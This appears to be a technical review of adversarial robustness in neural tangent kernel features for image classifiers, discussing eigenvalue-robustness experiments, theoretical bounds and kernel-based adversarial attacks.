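The features add up to the full prediction, but how each one behaves on new images has to be measured. Tsilivis and Kempe did this for two image problems. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many others predicted the label well on clean images but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. The attack was simple and the results are scatter plots, so some of these conclusions are more certain than others.

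### The measurement

The two problems were telling apart the ten digits of MNIST and telling cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10. For each, they computed the Gram matrix from exact formulas for infinitely wide networks, so they didn't need to train a network. The formulas covered fully connected networks with one to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over the image. They then examined the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues, 1% of the total.

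To score a feature, they used it alone as a classifier on held-out images. Its accuracy there is its usefulness, $\rho$. They then attacked every held-out image with FGSM, using the gradient of that feature and no other, and took the remaining accuracy as its robustness, an estimate of $\gamma$. In the two-class case the attacked image is

$$x - y\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_i(x)\big)$$

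which pushes the feature's output away from the correct label.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Ten digits | Car or airplane |
| Training images | 10,000 | 10,000 (5,000 per class) |
| Kernels plotted | Fully connected, 1 to 5 layers | Fully connected, 1 to 5 layers; convolutional, 1 and 2 layers |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10% | 50% |
| Ceiling for a single feature (at most two classes) | About 20% | 100% |
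| FGSM bound (pixels from 0 to 1) | 0.3 | 8/255, about 0.03 |

The figure of 10,000 for MNIST comes from the supplement's description of the plots, but the main text gives 50,000. The bound for MNIST is almost ten times the bound for CIFAR-10, so the robustness scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

A high robustness score means little unless the feature also helps predict the label. A classifier that labels every photograph "car" is right half the time, and no attack can change that. The feature with the largest eigenvalue can behave this way. If no pixel value is negative, the entries of the Gram matrix for a standard fully connected ReLU network are all positive, and by Perron's theorem the entries of its leading eigenvector all have the same sign. The first feature therefore has the same sign on every photograph and scores 50% with or without an attack. Centring the pixel values,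 a common preprocessing step, can remove this effect.

### What the plots show

Each plot has one dot per feature, placed by usefulness and robustness and coloured by eigenvalue rank. On both datasets, high-ranked features tend to be more robust. The CIFAR-10 plots reach about 80% on the usefulness axis and 60% on the robustness axis. They also show many features that classify clean images better than chance but have robustness near zero. Ilyas and colleagues had inferred these brittle features from retraining experiments, and the features are now available as explicit functions that can be evaluated on any image.

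The strength of the link between a feature's eigenvalue and its robustness has to be judged by eye. Tsilivis and Kempe don't give a count of robust features or a correlation between eigenvalue and robustness, and they describe the shaded boxes that mark regions of the plots as arbitrary. When they present the plots, they write that the top features "tend to be robust", but in their list of contributions they write that robust features "overwhelmingly" belong to the top of the spectrum. The first wording is safer. They also show brittle features from both earlier and later parts of the spectrum, so a high-ranking feature isn't necessarily robust.

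Some dots just above the guessing line may also be there by chance. A CIFAR-10 feature counts as useful if its accuracy is above 50%. The standard test set has 2,000 photographs of cars and airplanes. On that many photographs, a feature with no predictive value would score above 50% about half the time, but would reach 52% less than one time in twenty. Chance therefore doesn't explain the features at 60% or 70%, but the number of dots above the line overstates the number of useful features.

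### What the features look like

Tsilivis and Kempe displayed the gradients $\nabla_x f_i(x)$ of the first five features of all seven kernels for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car. The strongest pixels in these images are those where a small change most affects the feature's output. In their reading, the fourth feature seems to represent the image's dominant colour and the fifth seems to capture horizontal edges. The brittle features look like random noise to a person. Lecture notes by Cagnetta and colleagues, including Tsilivis and Kempe, reproduce several examples and report that some of these features are still very accurate at telling cars from airplanes.

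These pictures are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. With a linear kernel, a feature is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient is the same for every photograph and one picture describes it completely. With a nonlinear kernel, the gradient varies between photographs, so a picture shows only how the feature responds to small changes in one photograph of a car. A name such as "dominant colour" is then a guess about how the feature behaves on other photographs.

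One could check the guess with a score that Lin later used on language models and other networks. Lin lists how strongly a known property is present in each data point, then computes the absolute cosine similarity between this list and an eigenvector. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, up to sign and scale. For the fourth feature, the list could hold the average redness or blueness of each photograph. The score helps identify what an eigenvector represents, but it doesn't measure robustness.

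### Agreement between architectures

Within each dataset, the scatter plots change little across architectures, and the gradient pictures of the leading features are also fairly consistent. Tsilivis and Kempe take this as a sign that the features are universal. If so, the brittle features would come mainly from the data rather than a particular network design, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer.

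However, the seven kernels are not independent tests. Five of them belong to fully connected networks, and the kernel for each depth is a fairly simple function of the kernel for a network with one layer fewer. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a proof that, in the infinite-width limit, fully connected networks of different depths are essentially the same learning method. We would therefore expect these five to agree closely whatever the data.

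The comparison between fully connected and convolutional kernels is more informative, because a convolutional kernel takes account of which pixels are neighbours. The published plots allow this comparison only for CIFAR-10, and only for convolutional networks of one and two layers. Tsilivis and Kempe kept to fairly simple models for their pictures because derivatives of the kernel take a lot of computation. The evidence therefore supports similarity between two families of shallow or simple networks on one pair of classes. It doesn't cover the deep convolutional networks and transformers used in practice.

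### Which conclusions survive the limits of the test

A real attacker uses a single perturbation to target the full prediction, which sums the outputs of all the features. A feature that gives the right answer under every allowed perturbation also gives it under this one. A brittle feature may still give the right answer too, because the perturbation that breaks it may be a different one. Even if it fails, the effect on the prediction may be small, because accuracy depends only on the sign of a feature's output and not on how much the feature contributes to the sum.

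In the four-point example from the previous section, the second feature's scores stay the same throughout training, but the attack on the full prediction fails on all four points until training has fitted about 80% of that feature.

The plots therefore show that the converged kernel prediction contains brittle features. Tsilivis and Kempe also conclude that networks rely on both robust and brittle features. That is true in the sense that both kinds are terms in the sum, but it doesn't establish how much of a network's vulnerability comes from the brittle ones. Determining that would require the size of each feature's contribution as well as its scores, for example its share of the training labels, $(v_i^{\top}Y)^2/n$.

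FGSM is a weak attack, which casts doubt on the robust labels but not on the brittle ones. It tries one perturbation per image, whereas $\gamma$ accounts for every allowed perturbation, so the measured score can be too high but not too low. If a single step already reduces a feature's accuracy to zero, a stronger attack can't raise it. A feature that keeps 30% accuracy after one step might keep less after forty steps of PGD.

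If a feature is linear, the single-step attack is already the worst case, and some evidence suggests that the features in this experiment are close to linear within the allowed bound. The same researchers attacked the full kernel and tested the resulting images on classifiers built from the kernel's most robust features. Ten steps of PGD and one step of FGSM gave overlapping accuracy curves. The researchers didn't report PGD scores for individual features.

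The threshold for robustness is also low, since any accuracy under attack clearly above zero counts as robust. If a feature predicts "car" for every car and for 60% of the airplanes, its clean accuracy is 70%. If an attack then flips every correct airplane prediction and none of the car predictions, its robust accuracy is 50%. The feature still counts as robust, even though it now predicts "car" for everything and no longer distinguishes the classes. On balanced two-class data, only a robust accuracy above 50% shows that information about the label has survived. The ranking of features by robustness doesn't depend on the threshold, so this objection doesn't affect the trend along the spectrum, but it may undermine the claim that a given feature is robust.

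The trend has been shown only within the first 100 features, the leading 1%. For the other 9,900, there are a few pictures but no published scores, and near-ties between eigenvalues would make the scores of individual features hard to interpret. The claim that the rest of the spectrum is brittle is therefore an extrapolation, though a plausible one given the theory on why large eigenvalues should favour robustness.

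Both datasets are small and simple by current standards, and all the scores are for idealized kernels, so it is unclear how general the link between eigenvalue and robustness is. These limits don't weaken the finding that robust and brittle features coexist in these kernels, since a few clear cases are enough to establish it.

### Later tests

No one seems to have published a replication of the full measurement, either on other images or with a stronger attack. In April 2026, Hou, Peng and Yang still described the robustness of kernel-regime models that overfit under ordinary training as largely unexplored (*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*). They prove theorems about the full prediction, not its individual features.

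The closest follow-up is a small check by Singh and colleagues on artificial data. They drew 1,000 points in 100 dimensions from a Gaussian distribution, with variance about 1.32 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and computed the NTK features of a one-layer linear network. When they perturbed the inputs with strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the outputs of features with larger eigenvalues moved less.

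This agrees with the 2022 result, but the test is much easier. A feature whose outputs are all tiny can get every answer wrong after those outputs change very little, so the size of the change doesn't measure the loss of accuracy. The spectrum is also narrow. By random-matrix theory, the nonzero eigenvalues for data like these should lie within about a factor of four of one another, a much smaller spread than Jacot and colleagues found for MNIST digits. Because 99 of the 100 directions have the same true variance, the eigenvectors among them depend mostly on chance.

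*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) tests principal components rather than NTK features, but its attack targets the whole classifier. The experiment sorts directions in the data into robust and non-robust ones, then confines the attack to one group or the other. The first task is to separate CIFAR-10 cars from trucks using the first 2,500 principal components. The second is to tell odd-numbered from even-numbered classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using 500 components.

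| Error rate | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Attack in all directions | 26.45% | 6.35% |
| Attack in non-robust directions only | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| Attack in robust directions only | 22.30% | 4.27% |

The non-robust directions alone account for all of the damage on CIFAR-10 and about five sixths of it on Fashion-MNIST. These results provide evidence about the full prediction, which the single-feature scores do not. However, principal components closely match NTK features only for a linear kernel.

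Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, looked for brittle features without using a kernel. They repeated the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on five sets of small medical images, including CT scans and microscope slides of tissue, with random target classes and an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4/255. Networks trained on the resulting images scored well above chance on the real test images of all five sets. They scored 59.24% on tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, against 50%. Under attack, these networks got at most 0.04% right.

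Mouton and colleagues also tested ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and changes of contrast. On clean tissue slides, a standard network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. On corrupted slides, the standard network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. They believe the standard network dropped further because it relies on brittle features. Useful but brittle features therefore also occur outside photographs of cars and airplanes. This method can't detect whether they sit below the robust ones in the kernel's spectrum for medical images too, because it treats everything the network learned from the perturbations as a single block.

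## Why should features with large eigenvalues be more robust?

On digits, and on cars and airplanes, features with larger eigenvalues tended to withstand attack better. Tsilivis and Kempe reported this observation and suggested that it occurs because the leading features are low-frequency functions of the input, which vary slowly and so change little under a small perturbation. A simpler possible explanation is that a leading feature may depend on a direction along which the training images differ a lot, such as overall brightness, so a small shift covers only a small part of the range. Both explanations can be right, but one probably matters more than the other for photographs.

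### A bound with the eigenvalue in the denominator

Singh and colleagues set out to prove the observation. Their Proposition 5.2 assumes that the gradient of the kernel changes smoothly with the input, and concludes that an allowed perturbation $\delta$ changes the $i$-th NTK feature by at most a constant times $1/\lambda_i$. The proof is short. In the definition of the feature, only the row of similarities $\Theta(x,X)$ depends on $x$, so a first-order expansion gives

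$$f_i(x+\delta)-f_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\delta^{\top}\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,v_i^{\top}Y$$

The smoothness assumption limits the remainder. The proof then treats everything to the right of $1/\lambda_i$ as a constant.

That last step is very loose because the rest of the expression also depends on $i$. With a linear kernel, $\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)\,v_i$ is the sum of the training inputs weighted by the entries of $v_i$, which has length $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. This cancels a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ in the denominator, so the largest possible change under a perturbation of Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$ is $\|\delta\|\,|v_i^{\top}Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. In the four-point example, where the features were $0.5x_1$ and $5x_2$, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 300 but the weights only by a factor of 10.

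A more serious problem is that the result is only an upper bound on how far a feature can move. The bound is large when the eigenvalue is small, but the proof doesn't show that the feature actually moves that far. Singh and colleagues write the bound with a symbol that normally means growth at exactly the stated rate, yet their argument contains an inequality in one direction only. It supports the claim that large-eigenvalue features are stable, but not the claim that small-eigenvalue features are brittle.

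A small case shows the gap. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 training inputs lie at $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, the other ten lie at $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, and the label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. The linear kernel has eigenvalues 990 and 10, and the two features are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$. An attacker has to shift the second coordinate by 1 to cancel the second feature on one of the ten inputs, which is exactly what it takes to cancel the first feature on the other 990. The second eigenvalue is 99 times smaller only because fewer inputs show the pattern. (Used alone, the second feature would not count as useful, since it outputs zero on 99% of the data. In the full prediction it decides the ten inputs that need it.)

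The numerical check that accompanies the proposition can't settle much either. It is the test on artificial data from the previous section, where the spectrum is so narrow that features would differ by at most a factor of four under a $1/\lambda$ law and a factor of two under a $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ law. The factor $v_i^{\top}Y$ also varies between features, and the description of the experiment does not include the labels.

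The variance of the one special direction, $1+\sqrt{100/1000}\approx1.32$, is also an odd choice. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, this is exactly the threshold in random-matrix theory at which such a direction begins to stand out from sampling noise. The leading eigenvector in this test therefore probably points in a mostly random direction.

### The norm in the kernel's function space

A better measure comes from the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions made up of all weighted sums $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\Theta(x,x_j)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\|f\|^2=a^{\top}\Theta(X,X)\,a$, where $a$ is the list of weights. The kernel also assigns to each input $x$ a vector $\Phi(x)$, possibly with infinitely many entries, such that $\Theta(x,x')$ is the inner product of $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$.

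Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, start from a standard inequality that ties these objects to stability:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \;\le\; \|f\|\;\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|$$

The second factor depends on the kernel and the perturbation and is the same for every function. All differences between features sit in the norm. For an NTK feature the weights are $a=(v_i^{\top}Y/\lambda_i)\,v_i$, and since $v_i^{\top}\Theta(X,X)v_i=\lambda_i$,

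$$\|f_i\|^2=\frac{(v_i^{\top}Y)^2}{\lambda_i^2}\,\lambda_i=\frac{(v_i^{\top}Y)^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad \|f_i\|=\frac{|v_i^{\top}Y|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

With the linear kernel, $\Phi(x)$ is $x$, and the norm is the length of the weight vector. In the four-point example, the norms are $\sqrt3/\sqrt{12}=0.5$ and $1/\sqrt{0.04}=5$, which are the weights of the two features.

Distinct NTK features are perpendicular in this space, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole prediction. For the four points the total is $0.25+25=25.25$. The brittle feature contributes 99% of this total, though it accounts for a quarter of the labels.

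The norm limits how much the output moves, but whether the sign flips also depends on how large the output was to begin with. On the training inputs the typical (root-mean-square) output of a feature is $|v_i^{\top}Y|/\sqrt n$. Dividing this by the norm gives the distance that $\Phi(x)$ typically has to travel before the feature can change sign:

$$\frac{|v_i^{\top}Y|/\sqrt n}{|v_i^{\top}Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_i}{n}}$$

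The match with the labels cancels, leaving only the eigenvalue. This seems to be the cleanest argument for the pattern in the scatter plots. For the four points, the distances are 1.73 and 0.1, and an attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.2 can overcome only the smaller one.

The formula averages over the training set, though, so it can underestimate the robustness of a feature that few inputs use. In the example with 1,000 points, it gives 0.1 for the second feature, although each of the ten inputs that use it can withstand a shift of nearly 1. The output of a feature with a small eigenvalue may also be smaller on new inputs than on the training set, which would make that feature easier to flip than the formula predicts.

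Other work on kernels also uses this norm as a stand-in for robustness. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) lets the attacker add any vector of length up to $r$ to $\Phi(x)$, instead of perturbing $x$. If $r$ is large enough to cover every change in $\Phi(x)$ that an allowed input perturbation can cause, the worst-case error under this attack is an upper bound on the true adversarial error. For squared error, this bound is $(|y-f(x)|+r\|f\|)^2$. A function with a small norm is therefore safe against both attacks. A large norm makes the function vulnerable to changes in $\Phi(x)$, but not necessarily to changes in $x$, because the vector the attacker would choose may not correspond to any real image.

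### Why ReLU kernels give a weaker guarantee

How much protection a small norm offers depends on how far $\Phi(x)$ moves when the input moves. For a linear kernel the two distances are equal. Bietti and Mairal proved that no such proportionality holds for the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network: the ratio of the two distances has no upper limit as the inputs get closer. What they could prove for inputs of length 1 is

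$$\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\|x'-x\|}+2\,\|x'-x\|$$

The right-hand side is 0.12 for a perturbation of length 0.01 and 0.0102 for one of length 0.0001. Making the perturbation a hundred times smaller therefore shrinks the bound only by a factor of about 12.

The square root comes from the gradients with respect to the first layer, which contain the derivative of ReLU. This derivative is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. Two unit-length inputs separated by a small angle $\theta$ fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a share $\theta/\pi$ of the neurons, and each of these neurons switches a whole block of the gradient on or off. The squared distance between the two gradients is therefore proportional to $\theta$, whereas for a smooth function it would be proportional to $\theta^2$.

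An actual NTK feature can change by as much as this guarantee allows. This happens, for example, with only two training inputs of length 1, separated by a small angle $\theta$ and with opposite labels, when the output layer is frozen and the kernel is $\left(\frac12-\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)x^{\top}x'$. The eigenvector proportional to $(1,-1)$ has an eigenvalue of about $\theta/2\pi$, so the feature's norm is about $\sqrt{4\pi/\theta}$. The distance between $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$ is about $\sqrt{\theta/\pi}$. The product of the norm and this distance is 2, which is exactly how much the feature changes between $+1$ at one input and $-1$ at the other.

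So here a small eigenvalue does force the feature to be brittle. Hou and colleagues proved more generally that, for deep ReLU kernels on inputs of a fixed dimension, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix lies between two constant multiples of the distance between the closest pair of training inputs. The effect on robustness depends on the labels. If the two neighbours share a label, $v_i^{\top}Y$ is zero in the two-point case and the feature vanishes. If their labels differ, for example because someone mislabelled one of them, fitting both requires a steep function.

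*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) argues that Bietti and Mairal's proof contains a mistake, because the similarity to one fixed input changes at most in proportion to the perturbation, at least locally. This is true of a single kernel function and of any finite sum of them, including every NTK feature. But the published proposition is about $\Phi$, and it is compatible with this property of individual features. Each feature has some maximum slope, but its norm alone doesn't determine that slope.

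One can still bound the slope through the weights $a$, whose length is $|v_i^{\top}Y|/\lambda_i$, which gives the same $1/\lambda_i$ factor as Proposition 5.2. This derivation is also sounder for ReLU networks, where the smoothness assumption of Singh and colleagues fails because the similarity to a training input has a corner at that input, so the kernel's gradient jumps there. The bound with $1/\lambda_i$ shrinks in proportion to the perturbation, so it is tighter than the bound from the function-space norm for very small perturbations but looser for larger ones.

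The weakness is specific to ReLU networks with a trained first layer. If only the output layer trains, $\Phi(x)$ never moves further than $x$ does. With the smooth activation $\log(1+e^u)$, it moves at most about 1.75 times as far for inputs of length 1. According to Bietti and Mairal, the extra smoothness makes the eigenvalues fall faster and the kernel worse at approximating functions that vary quickly, at least when only the output layer trains. They also point out that a network of finite width does not belong to the function space of the limiting kernel, and suggest that this mismatch might itself be a source of adversarial instability.

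### How much does frequency matter?

The suggestion about low frequencies is easiest to examine when the data is spread evenly over a sphere. In that case, the eigenfunctions of any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs are the spherical harmonics, which generalize sines and cosines to higher dimensions. Each harmonic has a degree $k$, which acts as its frequency. Degree 0 is a constant, degree 1 is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, and degree 2 includes products of two coordinates. With two coordinates, the sphere is a circle, and the harmonics of degree $k$ are the sine and cosine that complete $k$ cycles around it.

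All functions of the same degree share one eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues generally fall as the degree rises. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, Bietti and Mairal proved that the eigenvalue for degree $k$ falls like $k^{-d}$ for large $k$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. They also found that without bias terms the eigenvalues are zero for every odd degree from 3 up, so a feature of degree 5 requires bias terms or more layers. In *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), Simon, Dickens and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with four hidden layers on a sphere in eight dimensions and found that they decreased steadily up to degree 70.

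Robustness depends on how steep the functions are. If a spherical harmonic of degree $k$ has mean square 1 on the unit sphere, its average squared gradient is $k(k+d-2)$. The table compares degrees 1 and 5 for ten input coordinates and for 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

| | Degree 1 | Degree 5 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared gradient, $d=10$ | 9 | 65 | 7.2 |
| Mean squared gradient, $d=3{,}072$ | 3,071 | 15,375 | 5.0 |
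| Typical gradient (square root), $d=10$ | 3.0 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Typical gradient (square root), $d=3{,}072$ | 55 | 124 | 2.2 |
| Number of independent functions, $d=10$ | 10 | 1,782 | 178 |
| Number of independent functions, $d=3{,}072$ | 3,072 | about $2.3\times10^{15}$ | about $7\times10^{11}$ |

At image size, a feature of degree 5 is typically only 2.2 times as steep as a linear one, but their eigenvalues differ far more. The eigenvalues of all the functions add up to the kernel value of an input with itself, which limits the sum for any one degree. There are at least $7\times10^{11}$ times as many functions of degree 5 as of degree 1, so unless degree 5 accounts for a larger part of the total, its eigenvalue is smaller by at least that factor.

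The function-space norm is a poor guide to steepness here. For functions of equal mean square, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which suggests that steepness differs by a factor of nearly a million. A result from Hou and colleagues helps explain why the norm is misleading. They showed that, on a unit cube, the function space of a deep ReLU kernel is a Sobolev space of order $(d+1)/2$, so its norm depends on derivatives up to that order. At image size that order is more than 1,500, while the effect of a small perturbation depends mainly on the first derivative.

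A more basic problem with the sphere as a model of photographs is that even its linear features are fragile. Dividing the typical output, 1, by the typical gradient, 55, gives a distance of 0.018, so a well-chosen shift of 1.8% of the input's length can flip a linear feature. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, that is a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the bound that Ilyas and colleagues used in their experiments. The leading features of real photographs are more robust, which is possible because photographs, unlike points spread evenly over a sphere, vary a great deal in a few directions, such as brightness and large patches of colour, and very little in most others.

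On the sphere, frequency also can't explain the trend in the scatter plots, which covered the first 100 features. On an evenly covered sphere with 3,072 coordinates, one constant and 3,072 linear functions would normally come before anything of degree 2, so the first 100 features would all have degree 0 or 1 and show no trend. Real images are distributed much less uniformly, and some nonlinear functions may well reach the top 100. Even so, unequal variance probably explains most of the trend in the plots.

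Part of the confusion arises because "frequency" can refer either to the fineness of detail in an image or to how quickly a function varies over the sphere of inputs. A function that sums pixels with alternating signs in a fine checkerboard pattern responds to high-frequency detail in the image, but it is linear, so it has the lowest nonconstant frequency on the sphere. If the data are spread uniformly over the sphere, it has the same eigenvalue as a function that measures average brightness. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the checkerboard sum varies little between images. With a linear kernel, its eigenvalue is small for that reason alone.

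### The steepness of the whole prediction

Simon and colleagues went from single eigenfunctions to the function that kernel regression learns. Write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients $c_i$. Their framework predicts that training on $n$ examples recovers, on average, a fraction $L_i$ of each coefficient, which they call its learnability:

$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

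The constant $\kappa$ is the same for all eigenfunctions. Without regularization, it is the value for which the $L_i$ sum to $n$, the number of training examples, so a higher $L_i$ for some eigenfunctions means a lower $L_i$ for others. The model learns an eigenfunction almost completely if its eigenvalue is far above $\kappa$, and hardly at all if it is far below.

Their formula for the mean squared gradient of the learned function sums over pairs of eigenfunctions. On a sphere the cross terms vanish, and after substituting their expressions for the mean and variance of the learned coefficients one gets

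$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \hat f(x)\|^2=\sum_i k_i(k_i+d-2)\;L_i^2\left(c_i^2+\frac{E}{n}\right)$$

where $k_i$ is the degree of eigenfunction $i$ and $E$ is the expected squared error on new data. The term with $c_i^2$ is steepness that the target itself has. The term with $E/n$ comes from the limited training sample, which leads the regression to include eigenfunctions that the target doesn't contain. Functions of high degree are steep, but their learnability is so low that each of them adds very little.

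To test the formula, they fitted linear targets on spheres of increasing dimension, using a polynomial kernel of degree 3, and computed the gradients numerically. The formula's predictions matched these gradients well, particularly for large samples and high dimensions. The learned function did not become much steeper than the target as the dimension grew. They had expected it to, because of a common belief that adversarial vulnerability is an inevitable result of high dimension.

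This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the learned functions were robust. The experiment measured their steepness relative to the target, and the table shows that a linear target on a high-dimensional sphere is already steep relative to its outputs. The experiment also used a kernel that was not an NTK, and its targets were the easiest nonconstant ones.

### Why large-eigenvalue features come first in training

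The eigenvalue also determines how fast a feature is learned, since by time $t$ training has fitted a share $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of feature $i$. When the eigenvalue is large, inputs on which the feature has the same sign are similar to each other, so a correction on one also helps the others. When the eigenvalue is small, the feature has opposite signs on similar inputs, so corrections on one input mostly undo those on another.

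Early in training, this suppresses the steep features more than their final norms would suggest. At time $t$ the norm of feature $i$ is

$$\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big)\,\frac{|v_i^{\top}Y|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

When $\eta\lambda_i t$ is small, this is roughly $\eta t\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,|v_i^{\top}Y|$, which increases with the eigenvalue. In the four-point example, at $\eta t=0.25$ the network has fitted 95% of the robust feature and 1% of the brittle one, and the prediction is about $0.475x_1+0.05x_2$. At convergence it is $0.5x_1+5x_2$. Tsilivis and Kempe think this order of learning explains why networks lose robustness as they gain accuracy during ordinary training. It is also why stopping early might work as a defence.

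### A leading direction that has nothing to do with the label

None of this makes a leading feature useful. Proposition 5.1 of Singh and colleagues states the missing condition. They consider a model $\beta^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features, and let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero, the learned weights are

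$$b^{(t)}=\sum_i\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\big)\,u_i\,u_i^{\top}\beta$$

Directions with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first, as in the kernel regime. By the proposition, they are robust only if they align with the true signal $\beta$.

Their measure of a direction's robustness is $\lambda_i(\beta^{\top}u_i)^2$, which combines both requirements, but it is less informative about attacks than it looks. If $\beta$ comes from kernel regression on the training data, the expression equals $(v_i^{\top}Y)^2/n$, the share of the labels that feature $i$ accounts for, and the eigenvalue drops out. They derive the measure from a bound that subtracts the same attack penalty for every direction, so the ranking depends only on how informative each direction is. In the four-point example, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. These rank the two features correctly but don't show that an attack destroys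 the second one completely.

An example shows why alignment is needed. Let the first coordinate be the brightness of a photograph and the second a faint texture. The points $(3,0.1)$ and $(-3,0.1)$ have label $+1$, and the points $(3,-0.1)$ and $(-3,-0.1)$ have label $-1$. The linear kernel has eigenvalues 36 and 0.04. The leading eigenvector separates bright from dark photographs. Each label occurs equally often in both groups, so $v_1^{\top}Y=0$ and the leading feature is zero everywhere. The prediction is therefore $10x_2$, which depends only on the texture. It fits all four labels exactly, but shifting each point's texture by slightly more than 0.1 can flip the sign of every prediction.

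In a real sample the labels would rarely balance exactly, so the leading feature would be a small multiple of brightness. An attack would hardly ever flip this feature, but the feature would be right only about half the time. If the labels had marked each photograph as bright or dark, the same leading eigenvector would have produced a perfect and very robust feature. Relabelling the photographs doesn't change the Gram matrix, so the eigenvalues alone don't determine which leading features will be robust.

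## Can adversarial examples be computed from the kernel alone?

The kernel prediction is an explicit function of the input, so an attacker can differentiate it without training a network. Tsilivis and Kempe did this and found that the resulting images also fool real networks, provided the networks are wide enough for the kernel to approximate them. *The NTK Adversary* presented an earlier version of the attack in 2021. There is little evidence on whether the attack works against ordinary networks, and most of it is discouraging.

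### One step from a formula

At training time $t$ the prediction is $f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)^{\top}c_t$, where

$$c_t=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)Y$$

is a list of $n$ numbers, one per training input. Only the similarities $\Theta(x,X)$ depend on $x$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_x f_t(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{t,j}\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_j)$$

The attacker computes $c_t$ once. Each new image then needs only the derivatives of its similarity to the training inputs.

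With the same sigmoid and cross-entropy loss as before, the loss gradient is $-y\,\nabla_x f_t(x)$ times a positive number, which drops out when the attacker takes signs:

$$\tilde{x}=x-y\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big)$$

This is FGSM applied to the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe call it the optimal one-step attack, which is accurate if the output changes linearly within the allowed bound.

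Squared error, the loss that the regression minimizes, would be a poor choice for computing adversarial examples. Its gradient is proportional to $(f_t(x)-y)\,\nabla_x f_t(x)$, which is zero on every training input once the prediction fits the labels. If the output overshoots, say 1.5 for a label of $+1$, following the gradient to increase the squared error pushes the output even higher, so the classification stays correct.

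With more than two classes, the attack lowers the correct class's score relative to the wrong ones, weighting each wrong class by its predicted probability. Tsilivis and Kempe also derived two variants from a linear expansion of the output. One targets only the wrong class that can gain most on the correct one, and the other treats all wrong classes equally. They saw little difference in practice.

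For the two-layer ReLU kernel with a frozen output layer, differentiating by hand gives

$$\nabla_x\Theta(x,x')=\left(\frac12-\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)x'+\frac{\cos\theta}{2\pi\sin\theta}\left(x'-\frac{\|x'\|}{\|x\|}\cos\theta\;x\right)$$

where $\theta$ is again the angle between the two inputs. Before the attacker takes signs, the attack direction is therefore a weighted sum of training images plus a multiple of the image under attack. The same is true of every fully connected kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them.

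### What the attacker has to know

The formula requires the labeled training images and the network's architecture, which determines the kernel. If training stopped before convergence, the attacker also needs the learning rate and the number of steps to choose $t$. The attack doesn't use the trained weights or query the network. It also doesn't need the true label of the image under attack, because $y$ only determines which of two opposite directions to use, and the kernel's prediction can replace it.

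The usual way to attack a network without knowing its weights is a transfer attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this as an attack where the attacker has full access to a substitute model, makes adversarial examples on it, and sends no queries to the target while making them. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* studies a harder case where the attacker has no training set either and can only gather a few dozen examples from the same problem domain.

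| Attack | Target's weights | Queries to the target | Target's training data | Trained substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Query-based | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Optional |
| Transfer | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Needed |
| Kernel | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| No-box | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, trained on a few examples |

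Tsilivis and Kempe describe their attack as "training-free". The attacker runs no gradient descent, but solving for $c_t$ replaces training, since it yields the function that an infinitely wide network would have learned. Anyone with the architecture and the training data could also train a substitute network, so the method gives few additional people the ability to attack a model.

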